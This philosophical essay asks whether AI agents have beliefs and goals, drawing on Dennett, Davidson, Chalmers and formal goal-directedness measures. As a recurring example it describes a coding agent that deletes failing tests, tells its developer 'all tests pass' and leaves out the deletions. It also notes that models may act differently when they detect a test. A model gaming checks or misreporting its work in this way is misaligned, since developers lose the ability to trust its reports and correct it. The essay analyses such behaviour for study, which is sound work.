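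A coding agent that has just read test output showing one failure ought to believe that one test is failing, but what it ought to want is less clear. For humans, Dennett appeals to evolution, which designed people to want roughly what they should. Training plays a similar role for a language model, but developers train models to be helpful and also reward them for passing checks, and these suggest different predictions about what the agent will do with the failing test. *Making the "stance" explicit*, an online essay that applies Dennett's stances to AI, draws on Alex Turner's point that training an agent towards high reward doesn't imply that reward is its goal. The interpreter therefore has to try several hypotheses about what the agent wants and keep whichever predicts its behaviour best.

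If this method worked on everything, we would learn nothing from it. Dennett says we could describe the lectern in his lecture room as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to match. With a chess computer, we learn something new. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, and we can rule out the rest by asking what a player trying to win would do.

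This makes it sound as if having beliefs depends on how clever the observer is. Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians so good at physics that they could predict Wall Street particle by particle. We would be as simple to them as thermostats are to us, so it seems to follow that we would have no beliefs from their point of view. Dennett replies that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but its success depends on an objective pattern, which the Martians would be missing. When a broker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, many other finger movements and sounds would have had the same effect on the market. A Martian who predicted the actual movements without seeing that the others were equivalent would have missed that pattern.

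### When is a pattern real?

Critics still suspected that Dennett was treating beliefs as a useful fiction, and his early writing had encouraged them. The philosopher Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds hints in Dennett's first statement of the view, *Intentional Systems* (1971), that attributing beliefs to complex systems was convenient but strictly mistaken. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett instead defends what he calls a mild realism. He suggests that beliefs are like centres of gravity, which are abstract but worth taking seriously. He also offers a test, borrowed from the mathematics of data compression, for when a pattern is real.

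Take a square picture of 10,000 pixels with black and white stripes, each ten pixels wide. Sending it one pixel at a time takes 10,000 bits. Sending the rule for the stripes takes very few. Now suppose that the printer flips each pixel to the wrong colour with probability p. The receiver needs the rule and also needs to know which pixels are wrong. On average, the best code for the errors takes about 10,000 × H(p) bits, where

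H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) is the average number of bits per pixel needed to record whether each pixel is wrong. It is low when errors are rare, because a good code can encode long runs of correct pixels in few bits.

| Pixels flipped | Bits needed for the errors | Bits saved, before paying for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 810 | about 9,190 |
| 25% | about 8,110 | about 1,890 |
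| 50% | 10,000 | none |

With 25% of the pixels flipped, describing the picture as stripes plus errors is shorter than listing every pixel only if the errors are coded efficiently. Dennett's illustration lists the positions of the wrong pixels. But it takes about 13 bits to pick out one pixel from 10,000, so a list of 2,500 errors would take over 33,000 bits, more than three times as many as the picture itself. The pattern still passes his test, because a pattern is real if *some* description of the data is shorter than the data, whether or not anyone can think of that description. At 50% the stripes no longer help, because flipping each pixel on a fair coin toss leaves no trace of them.

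Dennett printed six striped frames of 900 dots in this way, with different amounts of noise. The same program, including the rule for the stripes, made all six, but he denies that the noisiest frame contains the pattern. He also produced similar bars by a different process, which clustered dots around certain points and then sharpened the contrast. So on his view, whether a pattern is present depends on the data and not on the process that produced it.

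Dennett disagreed on this point with Jerry Fodor, who thought beliefs are real only if the pattern we dimly see in behaviour also exists in the brain, as structures rather like sentences. In 1981 Dennett expected the brain to turn out to contain some version of these structures, because nobody had thought of another way for a finite brain to cope with so many situations. But he insisted that this was a further empirical claim, and that the pattern in behaviour would be real even if the brain contained no matching one.

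Intentional descriptions can be useful even to someone who can see the whole mechanism. Dennett's best argument for this is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off. In principle, one can build a computer out of these cells and program it to play chess. Dennett cites an estimate that it would need about ten trillion cells. A spectator could see every cell and use the rule to predict the machine's behaviour perfectly. But she could predict its next move in moments by asking what White's best move was, whereas applying the rule would take hundreds of thousands of steps across trillions of cells. A developer with access to a language model's weights is in much the same position. She can in principle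 calculate everything the model will do, but she will still do better to ask what it is trying to do.

However, the compression test is too easy to pass. An ordinary file-compression program can shrink an agent's log without attributing any beliefs, so compressibility shows that the log contains some pattern, but not that it is a pattern of beliefs. Dennett needs the further claim that no other description predicts so much for so little effort. It is also unclear whether intentional descriptions compress anything. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) notes that Dennett treats simple high-level models as compressed versions of a system's fine-grained behaviour, and argues that the practice of data scientists complicates this. If someone throws a brick at a man, we can predict that he will duck, but our prediction leaves out nearly everything about his atoms. It isn't a shorter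 record of their movements in the way that the stripes plus the errors are of the picture.

*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a different test, which measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. In a good case, a short program should be able to do this. The test would presumably exclude a game of chess that someone finds in the leaves of a tree using a codebook that already contains all the moves. Researchers have also tried to turn the intentional stance into a formula for detecting goals.

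*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets a different condition, that attributing a desire must connect facts that a physical explanation would leave separate. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many signals. No single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases, but "it wants food" does. A thermostat does one thing by one mechanism, so saying that it wants something adds nothing. Nam's agent seems more like the animal, because the commands in its three runs had little in common except the motive Nam saw in them, which was to appear to have done the work.

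Suppose, though, that researchers found one pattern of activations that was present in all three runs and absent when the agent worked honestly. The condition, applied strictly, would then make the intentional explanation redundant. Fodor would say that the researchers had found the agent's desire. He seems closer to the truth here, since discovering the mechanism of hunger didn't show that hunger wasn't real.

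### Interpreting from scratch

Davidson came to a similar view of belief by thinking about language. He imagined an interpreter who begins with no knowledge of what a speaker means or believes, and he called her task *radical interpretation*. Suppose she notices that the speaker accepts the sentence "es regnet" whenever it is raining. The sentence might mean that it is raining, and he believes that it is. Or the sentence might mean that it is snowing, and he is always wrong about the weather. Whether he accepts the sentence depends on both what it means and what he believes, so she can't work out either from this observation alone. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Davidson as saying that she must produce "simultaneously a theory of belief and a theory of meaning".

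She can do it by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about his surroundings and reasonably consistent, which philosophers call the *principle of charity*. This gives her a good enough idea of his beliefs to work out what his words mean, and she can then go back and find his mistakes. Some prefer a *principle of humanity*, which Byrne summarises as making the speaker as intelligible as possible rather than as truthful as possible. The two principles can lead to different readings. Under charity, we would tend to read "all tests pass" as a remark about the tests still in the folder, which makes Nam's agent truthful. If we followed the principle of humanity, we would ask why anyone would say that to a developer and leave out the deletions.

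Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what someone believes. Byrne generalises this into the thesis that x believes that p if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would judge that x believes that p. The interpreter's evidence can't include a list of x's beliefs, or the thesis would be trivial, but it could include some facts about x's insides. Byrne mentions telling the interpreter that x is a hollow shell controlled from Mars. Ned Block's "Blockhead", a machine that looks up all its replies in a vast table, raises a similar worry. But Byrne reports that Dennett and Davidson both thought the interpreter didn't need to look inside the head.

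David Lewis also wrote about radical interpretation, but he asked a different question. He started from all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asked about the facts of what Karl believes, wants and means: "how do the facts determine these facts?" This is a question about what constitutes Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings, whereas an actual interpreter has to find evidence for them. Since the physical facts include facts about Karl's brain, the answer to Lewis's question could involve mechanism.

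Davidson held both this view of belief and the causal theory of action. The two are compatible if interpretation determines which attitudes an agent has and causation determines which of them it acted on. A good interpreter would say that Larry wanted both a haircut and a cream soda, and it would be a further fact that he went to Gus's because he wanted the haircut. So a pattern in behaviour might be enough to make it true that a coding agent wanted the test suite to pass, without being enough to make it true that it deleted the test *because* it wanted this.

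Dennett would resist separating predictive patterns from causes so sharply, because he thinks that anyone who finds a predictive pattern has found a causal power. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign draws more people into a restaurant in New York than in Tokyo, and how readers understand the sign predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does. The example is convincing about what generally brings people in, but it is less helpful for explaining a single visit by someone who was hungry and had also arranged to meet a friend there.

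### Dispositions without an interpreter

One can drop the interpreter altogether and say that beliefs and desires just are dispositions to behave. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take the standard formula for this view, *dispositionalism*, from Robert Stalnaker. In paraphrase:

- Someone desires that P if they are disposed to do what would help to make P true, supposing their beliefs were true.
- Someone believes that P if they are disposed to do what would help to satisfy their desires, supposing P and their other beliefs were true.

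Stalnaker's formula explains belief and desire in terms of each other, so we can only test a whole set of beliefs and desires at once. Even then, the formula allows some very strange sets. Suppose an agent behaves as we would expect if it wanted its tests to pass. If we swap "pass" and "fail" throughout the beliefs and desires we attribute to it, so that it wants the tests to fail and is wrong about what makes them fail, its behaviour fits the formula just as well. An interpretationist can reject the swapped version because it makes the agent wrong about nearly everything to do with tests. A dispositionalist has to add something to the formula, perhaps a condition about which states of the world normally cause a belief.

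The formula also rules out beliefs without desires. The essay on making stances explicit says that it helps a lot to think of base models (language models that have only been pretrained) as having beliefs, but helps little to think of them as having goals. If Stalnaker is right, a base model can't literally have beliefs without having goals. Perhaps it is better described as having information.

Some dispositionalists think belief also requires dispositions to have conscious experiences. On Eric Schwitzgebel's view, a system that behaved like a believer but felt nothing could be at most a borderline case of belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think most theories of belief don't require this. They conclude that "language agents", which combine a language model with written records of their observations, plans and goals, have beliefs and desires according to both interpretationism and ordinary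 dispositionalism.

They illustrate this with Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues (2023) populated with such agents. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, met every other resident, invited them all, and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these conversations would be very hard to explain without mentioning the party. They are right, but Smallville is a poor test of whether behaviour is enough, because the agent's starting description, which the program fed into its planning, stated the goal in plain English. A representationalist, who requires an inner state with the right content, could cite that description as the state.

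### Real beliefs or quasi-beliefs?

A language model without such files is a better case for showing what interpretationism can explain. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the idea that models resemble photocopiers and printing presses, which pass on meaning that people have created. This idea has trouble when a model invents a new name for a new thing, because no earlier human text gave the name its meaning. If models can have intentions, the name may refer to that thing because the model intended it to. An interpretationist can attribute this intention to the model without finding anything in the network that corresponds to it.

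Lederman has since worked with Simon Goldstein on a version they call *objective interpretationism*, which compares psychology with geology. Tectonic plates are real if our best geological theory includes them, and it includes them because they help explain the data. In psychology, on this approach, the data are behaviour, so beliefs and desires exist if and only if the best theory of behaviour includes them. They would then be as real as tectonic plates, not merely "as if", even if that theory doesn't mention structured representations inside the system.

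This is a good answer to the complaint that interpretationism makes attitudes into mere instruments, but the comparison with geology also suggests an objection. Geologists study what they can see on the surface, but they also use earthquake waves to learn what lies underneath. If the best theory of tectonic plates can draw on evidence from below ground, it is hard to see why the best theory of a model's beliefs should ignore its activations. Goldstein and Lederman could answer that psychology is by definition the study of behaviour, but their case for excluding mechanism would then rest on that definition, which opponents will not accept. Or they could admit activations as evidence, and accept that a model's internals might overturn an interpretation that fits everything it does.

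The philosopher David Chalmers avoids this argument in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He says a system has a *quasi-belief* that p if an appropriate scheme would interpret its behaviour as believing that p, and he defines quasi-desires similarly. An interpretationist would give the same account of belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term. Someone can therefore say that a model quasi-believes a test is obsolete without deciding whether the model also believes it.

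Chalmers admits that it takes little to have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover it. The blogger Benjamin Congdon complains that on this definition ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, might quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, and that we will eventually have to decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. Many practical purposes don't require that decision. A developer who wants to know whether her agent will delete tests again can learn a good deal from its quasi-desires. But if lying requires a real belief that what one says is false, she can't tell whether the agent lied to her without deciding whether it has real beliefs.

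### Rival interpretations

Interpretationists must also say what happens when two interpretations fit equally well. The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that rival schemes for translating a language could both fit everything its speakers do, with no fact to decide between them. Davidson accepted this and thought it harmless. 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius are the same temperature, and two different reports of someone's beliefs might likewise describe the same beliefs.

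Dennett thought the matter was more serious. In his example, Brown and Jones have each interpreted their acquaintance Ella for years. They agree about most of what she thinks and wants, and they predict her behaviour equally well overall, but they sometimes make different mistakes. Brown now predicts that Ella will take her own life, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can dismiss his error as noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett held that there may be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs.

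This is hard to accept, especially when there is a decision to make. Suppose one engineer thinks a coding agent wants to do its work properly but is careless, while another thinks it only wants to look as if the work is done. Their predictions have been equally good so far, but they disagree about what the agent will do if someone gives it access to the audit logs. Dennett concedes that closer study of Ella's last moments would have favoured Brown, but says that such study means giving up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. Developers can make that switch with a language model, at least in part. If the activations clearly supported one engineer's interpretation, most people would say she had been right all along about what the agent wanted, whereas Dennett can say only that the developers now had a better way to predict what it would do.

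Chalmers has proposed that researchers aim for a running log of an AI system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes, derived from its internal processes. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that there may be no unique log to recover if incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well. The log would then depend partly on choices the researchers had made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or justify much stricter constraints. This matters for safety because whether an agent is trustworthy seems to depend on its beliefs and desires.

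The argument is strongest if the rival interpretations make the same predictions about everything the agent might ever do. But then it is less worrying for safety, because both interpretations predict the same harm or the same good conduct. The two engineers' interpretations, however, differ about the audit logs, so the engineers could build a copy of the agent, give it fake logs and watch what it does. If this test shows which interpretation is right, the engineers had only lacked evidence.

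In this respect AI agents may be easier to interpret than people. John McCarthy compared interpretation to code-breaking, where a longer message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. One conversation is like a short message, but developers can run the same model through thousands of variations on a situation, which nobody could do with Ella. However, a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in the copy than it would with the real logs.

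Not everyone sympathetic to Lewis's approach thinks indeterminacy is tolerable. A philosopher interviewed in *The Nature of Representation* (2015) recalled concluding, ten years earlier, that it would prevent the contents of beliefs from serving the purposes we need them for, and that the constraints Lewis and others had proposed didn't remove it. Dennett was less worried, because he thought radically different interpretations of a human being were possible in theory but hardly ever a problem in practice. In his view, people interact with their surroundings in so many ways that nearly all rival interpretations eventually fail.

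### Answers that change with the wording

A language model's behaviour may not support even one stable interpretation. For Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the crucial question is whether models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but the evidence as a whole inconclusive. Congdon is more sceptical. He says that a model's quasi-beliefs invert instantly when he tells it to act as a villain, and that something a single prompt can reverse is better described as a prediction about the context than as a state of mind.

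The villain isn't a very good example of a model without beliefs. A barrister who switches sides for a training exercise contradicts everything she said earlier, but nobody concludes that she has no beliefs. Someone interpreting the model's behaviour counts the instruction as evidence and attributes to the model a desire to play the part. She can then check whether the model steps out of character when something important is at stake. Another reply, from Goldstein and Lederman, is to treat each conversation as an agent with its own beliefs and desires. On that view, the villain and the helpful assistant are no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. But then a developer who learns what the agent in one conversation wants can't simply assume that the agent in the next wants the same thing.

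Changes that nobody asked for are more of a problem. Suppose a developer hasn't given an agent a part to play. In one conversation, she asks whether a test is out of date and whether it is still needed, and the agent says yes to both. People do this too, especially when they want to please. Dennett says that when someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs or to be deceiving himself, the rules of interpretation don't clearly settle what he believes, and there may be no fact about exactly what that is. If an agent's answers changed in this way on most subjects, there would be little pattern left to interpret.

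A defender of quasi-beliefs can reply, as Chalmers does, that a core of consistency is enough. That seems fair, since nobody is consistent about everything, but it leaves open how large the core has to be, and whether it has to hold within one conversation or across all of a model's conversations. It also doesn't settle what to say about a particular belief outside the core. An agent might be consistent about the syntax of a programming language and still give one explanation of a deleted test to a friendly developer and another to a suspicious one. Its reliability about syntax would be a reason to think it had some beliefs, but neither developer could infer from that what it believed about the test.

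## Can goals and intentions be inferred from behaviour by a formula?

Dennett left interpreters to judge when treating something as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well enough to be worth doing. Computer scientists have since tried to replace that judgement with a calculation. Their formulas take a record of what a system did, or would do, and return either a probability that it has a goal or a conclusion about what it intended. The best-known formulas use no information about the system's parts. If one of them worked, anyone could check a claim about an AI system's goals without examining its parts, so the assumptions behind these formulas matter.

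### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the idea that we can describe any system in two ways. A device description gives a rule for turning inputs into outputs. An agent description gives a goal and adds that the system does whatever best achieves it. The device description is better for a falling stone, because if we said that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it falls in a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that proposes moves reacts to the board without looking ahead, but its device description is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short.

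To turn this into a number, Orseau and colleagues ask how probable the system's behaviour would be under each kind of description. Nobody knows beforehand which device or which goal is the right one, so they take a weighted average over many. Let D be the average probability of the system's outputs, given its inputs, across all the devices they consider, and let G be the same average across all the agents. If a device and an agent were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

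P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

The agents can be imperfect. Each makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and G averages over different values of ε.

The experiment uses a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device can sense only what is in the cell ahead and remember only its last move, which still allows over 100 trillion rules. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. The scores below are −ln D and −ln G, so a lower score means a better prediction. A gap of 7 means one description made the path about 1,100 times as probable as the other did.

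| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | almost 0 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | over 99.9% |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | almost 0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | almost 100% |
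| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

The clumsy 66-step trip still counts as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach and a device with so little memory would rarely get there. The change of direction in the fifth row counts as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. When they didn't, the agent score rose to 92.1, which is much worse than the device score. So the result can depend on which kinds of agent the observer thought to include. In the last row, both descriptions fit poorly, but the formula has only two possible answers and divides the probability between them.

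### Six steps east

As a simplified example, suppose a creature on a grid might want to reach any of 16 places, and it takes six steps due east, straight towards one of them. The only device we consider moves at random, so it takes each of these steps with probability 1/4, and D = (1/4)⁶, or about 0.0002. An agent is equally likely to want any of the 16 places and takes each step along its route with probability 0.9. If we ignore agents that were going somewhere else and strayed, G = 0.9⁶/16, or about 0.0332. The probability that the creature is an agent is then 0.0332/(0.0332 + 0.0002), or about 99%.

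This is less impressive than it sounds, because random movement was a very weak alternative. Suppose the devices also include one that always goes east, with a sixteenth of the weight among devices, just as each goal has a sixteenth of the weight among agents. This device predicts all six steps with certainty, so D rises to about 0.063 and the probability of an agent falls to 35%, even though the creature's behaviour is the same. More steps east would lower that probability further, since each one multiplies G by 0.9 while the new device still predicts it with certainty.

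It helps to put the creature back at the start and build a wall across its path, with a gap to one side, so that the shortest route now takes eight steps, two of which aren't east. The always-east device would push against the wall forever. If the creature takes the route through the gap, that device is ruled out, and the random one had only a 1 in 65,536 chance of making those eight moves. Taking both trials together, the probability that the creature is an agent is then over 99.99%. If the creature stays pressed against the wall, the always-east device is by far the most likely explanation.

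Building the wall is an intervention, because the experimenter changes the situation instead of just collecting more observations. It is informative because "wants to get there" and "always goes east" both fit everything the creature had done so far but lead to different predictions about what it will do next. Nam's new rules for his coding agent worked much like the wall. His agent got past the first rule, where something that merely deleted failing tests would have been stuck.

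A sceptic can always write a longer rule, such as "go east unless there is a wall, in which case try north". Orseau and colleagues discuss giving longer rules less weight, so that a rule ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Each new kind of obstacle then makes the sceptic's rule longer and less probable, while "reach that place" stays the same length. But they also point out that one possible rule is a program that contains a goal and computes the best way to achieve it, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. It seems odd to count such a program as a device, since working out how to achieve a goal is what agents are supposed to do. Orseau and colleagues could also penalise rules that take a long time to compute, but then nearly everything might look like an agent, and they would have to penalise agents too. The answer therefore depends on how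 heavily the observer penalises length and computing time, which is why they call it a subjective probability.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. This avoids having to classify the system as either an agent or a device. Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at either end, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives its moves an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that always turns right scores 0, because it goes towards the cheese only half the time. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for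 the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that giving such mice a negative score could fix this.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, object that rigorous definitions of this sort are hard to compute outside toy worlds. Such definitions are easier to compute for a triangle with four moves and four balloons as possible goals than for a coding agent, because the agent can type any command and nobody has a complete list of its possible goals.

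### What if it would have happened anyway?

Even if we knew an agent's goals, we might want to know whether it intended a particular result. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention. In its simplest form, an agent that did *a* intended to cause an outcome *o* if some other action *a′* would have been just as good for the agent, had *a′* also been guaranteed to cause *o*. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still want to light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

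To apply this to the deleted test, suppose the agent gains 10 from a passing suite and loses 1 for deleting a file, perhaps because the developer might object. Deleting the test is then worth 9 and leaving it alone is worth 0.

- If the suite were guaranteed to pass, leaving the test alone would be worth 10, which is at least as good as 9. So the agent intended the suite to pass.
- If the file were guaranteed to disappear, the suite would pass and leaving the test alone would again be worth 10. So the agent intended the file to be gone, as a means to a passing suite.
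- If the developer were guaranteed to lose her check on that part of the program, but the test were still there and failing, leaving it alone would still be worth 0. So the agent didn't intend her to lose the check.

These answers are sensible, but the last one takes some care. The developer loses her check because the file is gone, and we have to imagine her losing it while the file is still there. We can do this only if whoever draws up the causal model has made the two separate variables.

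Ward and colleagues' full definition also covers agents with several reasons and outcomes that the agent brings about only in some circumstances. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing what to do, and let U be its utility. The agent intended the outcomes Y in the circumstances W if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed in W to what π would have produced],

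and no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would do. The last condition is there to stop people from adding side effects to the list.

Suppose the test was also out of date, and that the agent valued a tidy folder and a passing suite at 4 each. Deleting the test is worth 4 + 4 − 1 = 7. If either benefit alone were guaranteed, leaving the test would be worth only 4. If both were guaranteed, leaving it would be worth 8, which is more than 7, so by the definition the agent intended both. That is reasonable for something that adds up its utilities and acts on the total. But Davidson's Larry wanted a haircut and a cream soda, and went to Gus's only for the haircut. If he valued them equally, the definition has to treat them alike, even though he went for only one of them. It assumes that an agent always maximises utility and so acts on every reason it has, which excludes Davidson's problem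 of a person who has a reason but doesn't act on it.

The definition also takes for granted which events are the agent's choices. Ward and colleagues discuss an old example in which Louis sets out to kill his uncle, gets so nervous that he loses control of his car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. They say Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle this way because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. But if he had lost control because he recognised his uncle, he would be in the same position as Davidson's climber. Ward and colleagues could reply that losing control of the car wasn't a decision, which is surely right, but then the definition relies on the distinction that the climber's case makes hard to explain.

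The definition depends on the agent's own utilities and beliefs, which an observer usually doesn't know. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second, behavioural definition, in which an agent intended an outcome if it would behave differently were that outcome fixed in advance, subject to the same minimality conditions. This follows *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Ward and colleagues prove that their two definitions agree if the system maximises expected utility under every intervention and changes its policy only when it strictly gains. Observers also need to use the same causal model as the agent and be able to make enough interventions.

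Some tests of the behavioural definition are convincing. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin right in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so it hadn't been trying to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to treat himself, but when he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it told him to chew an aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get him help.

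In another test that went wrong, GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user repeated the request and added that he already knew how to make C-4. Its behaviour changed when the outcome was guaranteed, so the definition implies that it had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named C-4, or that it may have recognised them all along but given more weight to avoiding harm once he named it. GPT-4 could have intended to teach him only if the second explanation is right, but both explanations predict the same two replies.

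The developer would face a similar difficulty. She could tell her agent that the failing test no longer counts and see whether it still deletes the test. But this would also tell the agent that somebody has been looking at that test. If the deletions stopped, she wouldn't know whether the agent no longer needed to delete the test or had become more careful. The usual way to guarantee an outcome to a language model is to state the guarantee in the prompt, and the model may respond to that sentence in ways unrelated to the guarantee. She would do better to change the test suite so that it passes and let the agent discover this.

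### Too many goals

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. She interprets the system by inventing an environment that it supposedly believes it is in, which need not resemble the real one, and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

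This excludes no system, because every system has at least one permissible interpretation, and most have many. For example, if a goal is impossible to achieve, all behaviours are equally good ways of pursuing it, so any system could be interpreted as a perfectly rational agent with that goal.

Requiring a goal for which the system's behaviour is the *only* best one does not rule out such cases. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that any deterministic system, even a stone, meets this requirement, by constructing an environment in which the system loses all hope of success if it does anything other than what it actually does. A system that behaves randomly never meets it, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would each do just as well. A language model that draws its tokens at random would therefore fail the test, and the same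 model would pass if an engineer made it always take the most likely token, even though that change can't give goals to a model that lacked them.

Requiring beliefs to change sensibly over time doesn't narrow down the interpretations either. If an interpretation is permissible now, a version of Bayesian updating will always turn it into another permissible one when the system receives new information, so even the silly interpretations remain consistent indefinitely. This version of updating assumes that the system hasn't succeeded yet, because nothing it did after succeeding would matter.

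McGregor and colleagues describe their result as a sort of no-go theorem for attempts, such as Orseau and colleagues', to distinguish agents from other things by their behaviour. It shows that fitting the behaviour isn't enough, but Orseau and colleagues never said it was. An environment that demands exactly these moves takes as long to describe as the moves themselves, so a formula that favours short descriptions gives it hardly any weight. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't determine which interpretations are better, and that the "do exactly this or be doomed" belief would rarely if ever be a useful explanation. They suspect that what makes one interpretation better than another has to do with limits on memory and computation. If only simplicity excludes bad interpretations, though, we need a reason to think that simpler interpretations are truer and not just more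 convenient.

### Is it all in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system, and support this with variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering about are equally successful, so the formula can't distinguish them. If two mice are competing for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or just have a poor sense of smell. The calculations quickly become impossible as the number of choices grows.

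Their best argument is that a measure needs a precise goal to test, but any goal can be specified more precisely. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may or may not still go for the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. Similarly, the coding agent may want this test suite to pass, any test suite to pass, to please this developer, or to finish.

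They don't think looking inside a model would help, because the same goal can take many internal forms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. This result is weak evidence about other ways of looking inside. Xu and Rivera's classifiers, for example, used a model's activations and could distinguish between models trained in two different ways.

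*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more broadly that whether something is an agent at all depends on arbitrary choices, such as where to draw its boundary. This matters for coding agents, because a fault in the program that runs the language model's commands is a fault in the agent if we draw the boundary around both, but a fault in the environment if we draw it around the model alone.

The best reply to all this is that how well a description fits under *new* interventions is an objective fact. Two observers can choose different models, boundaries and prior weights, then predict what the creature will do when the wall goes up. One or both may be wrong, and they can't choose which. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we have chosen the frame, we can still be wrong about how fast a train is going. Physics also has exact rules for converting between frames, whereas *Agency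 Is Frame-Dependent* leaves the mathematics of its frames to later work. We could answer many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the mouse by experiment. If the mouse ignores cheese it can't eat until tomorrow, we have learned something about what it wants. We will never finish the list of questions, but that only means our description of its goal will stay somewhat vague, as descriptions of people's goals do.

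There is a mathematical result in favour of this reply. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who tries to work out what rewards an agent is pursuing. In a single environment, there may be infinitely many reward functions that explain everything the agent does. Some of this doesn't matter. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to exactly the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so they are the same incentives in different units. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose any environments she likes can eliminate the rest of the uncertainty, with only a small, logarithmic number of experiments. (The exception is an agent that doesn't care about anything, which might do whatever an agent with goals would do.)

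This seems to contradict McGregor and colleagues, whose theorist knows everything the system would do and still can't settle on one interpretation. But Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally in its actual environment, whereas McGregor and colleagues let the theorist adjust the agent's supposed beliefs as well as its goals. Almost any goal will fit if the beliefs are strange enough. Interventions can therefore identify an agent's goal only if we already know a good deal about what it believes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that Amin and Singh's assumptions are unlikely to hold for such agents.

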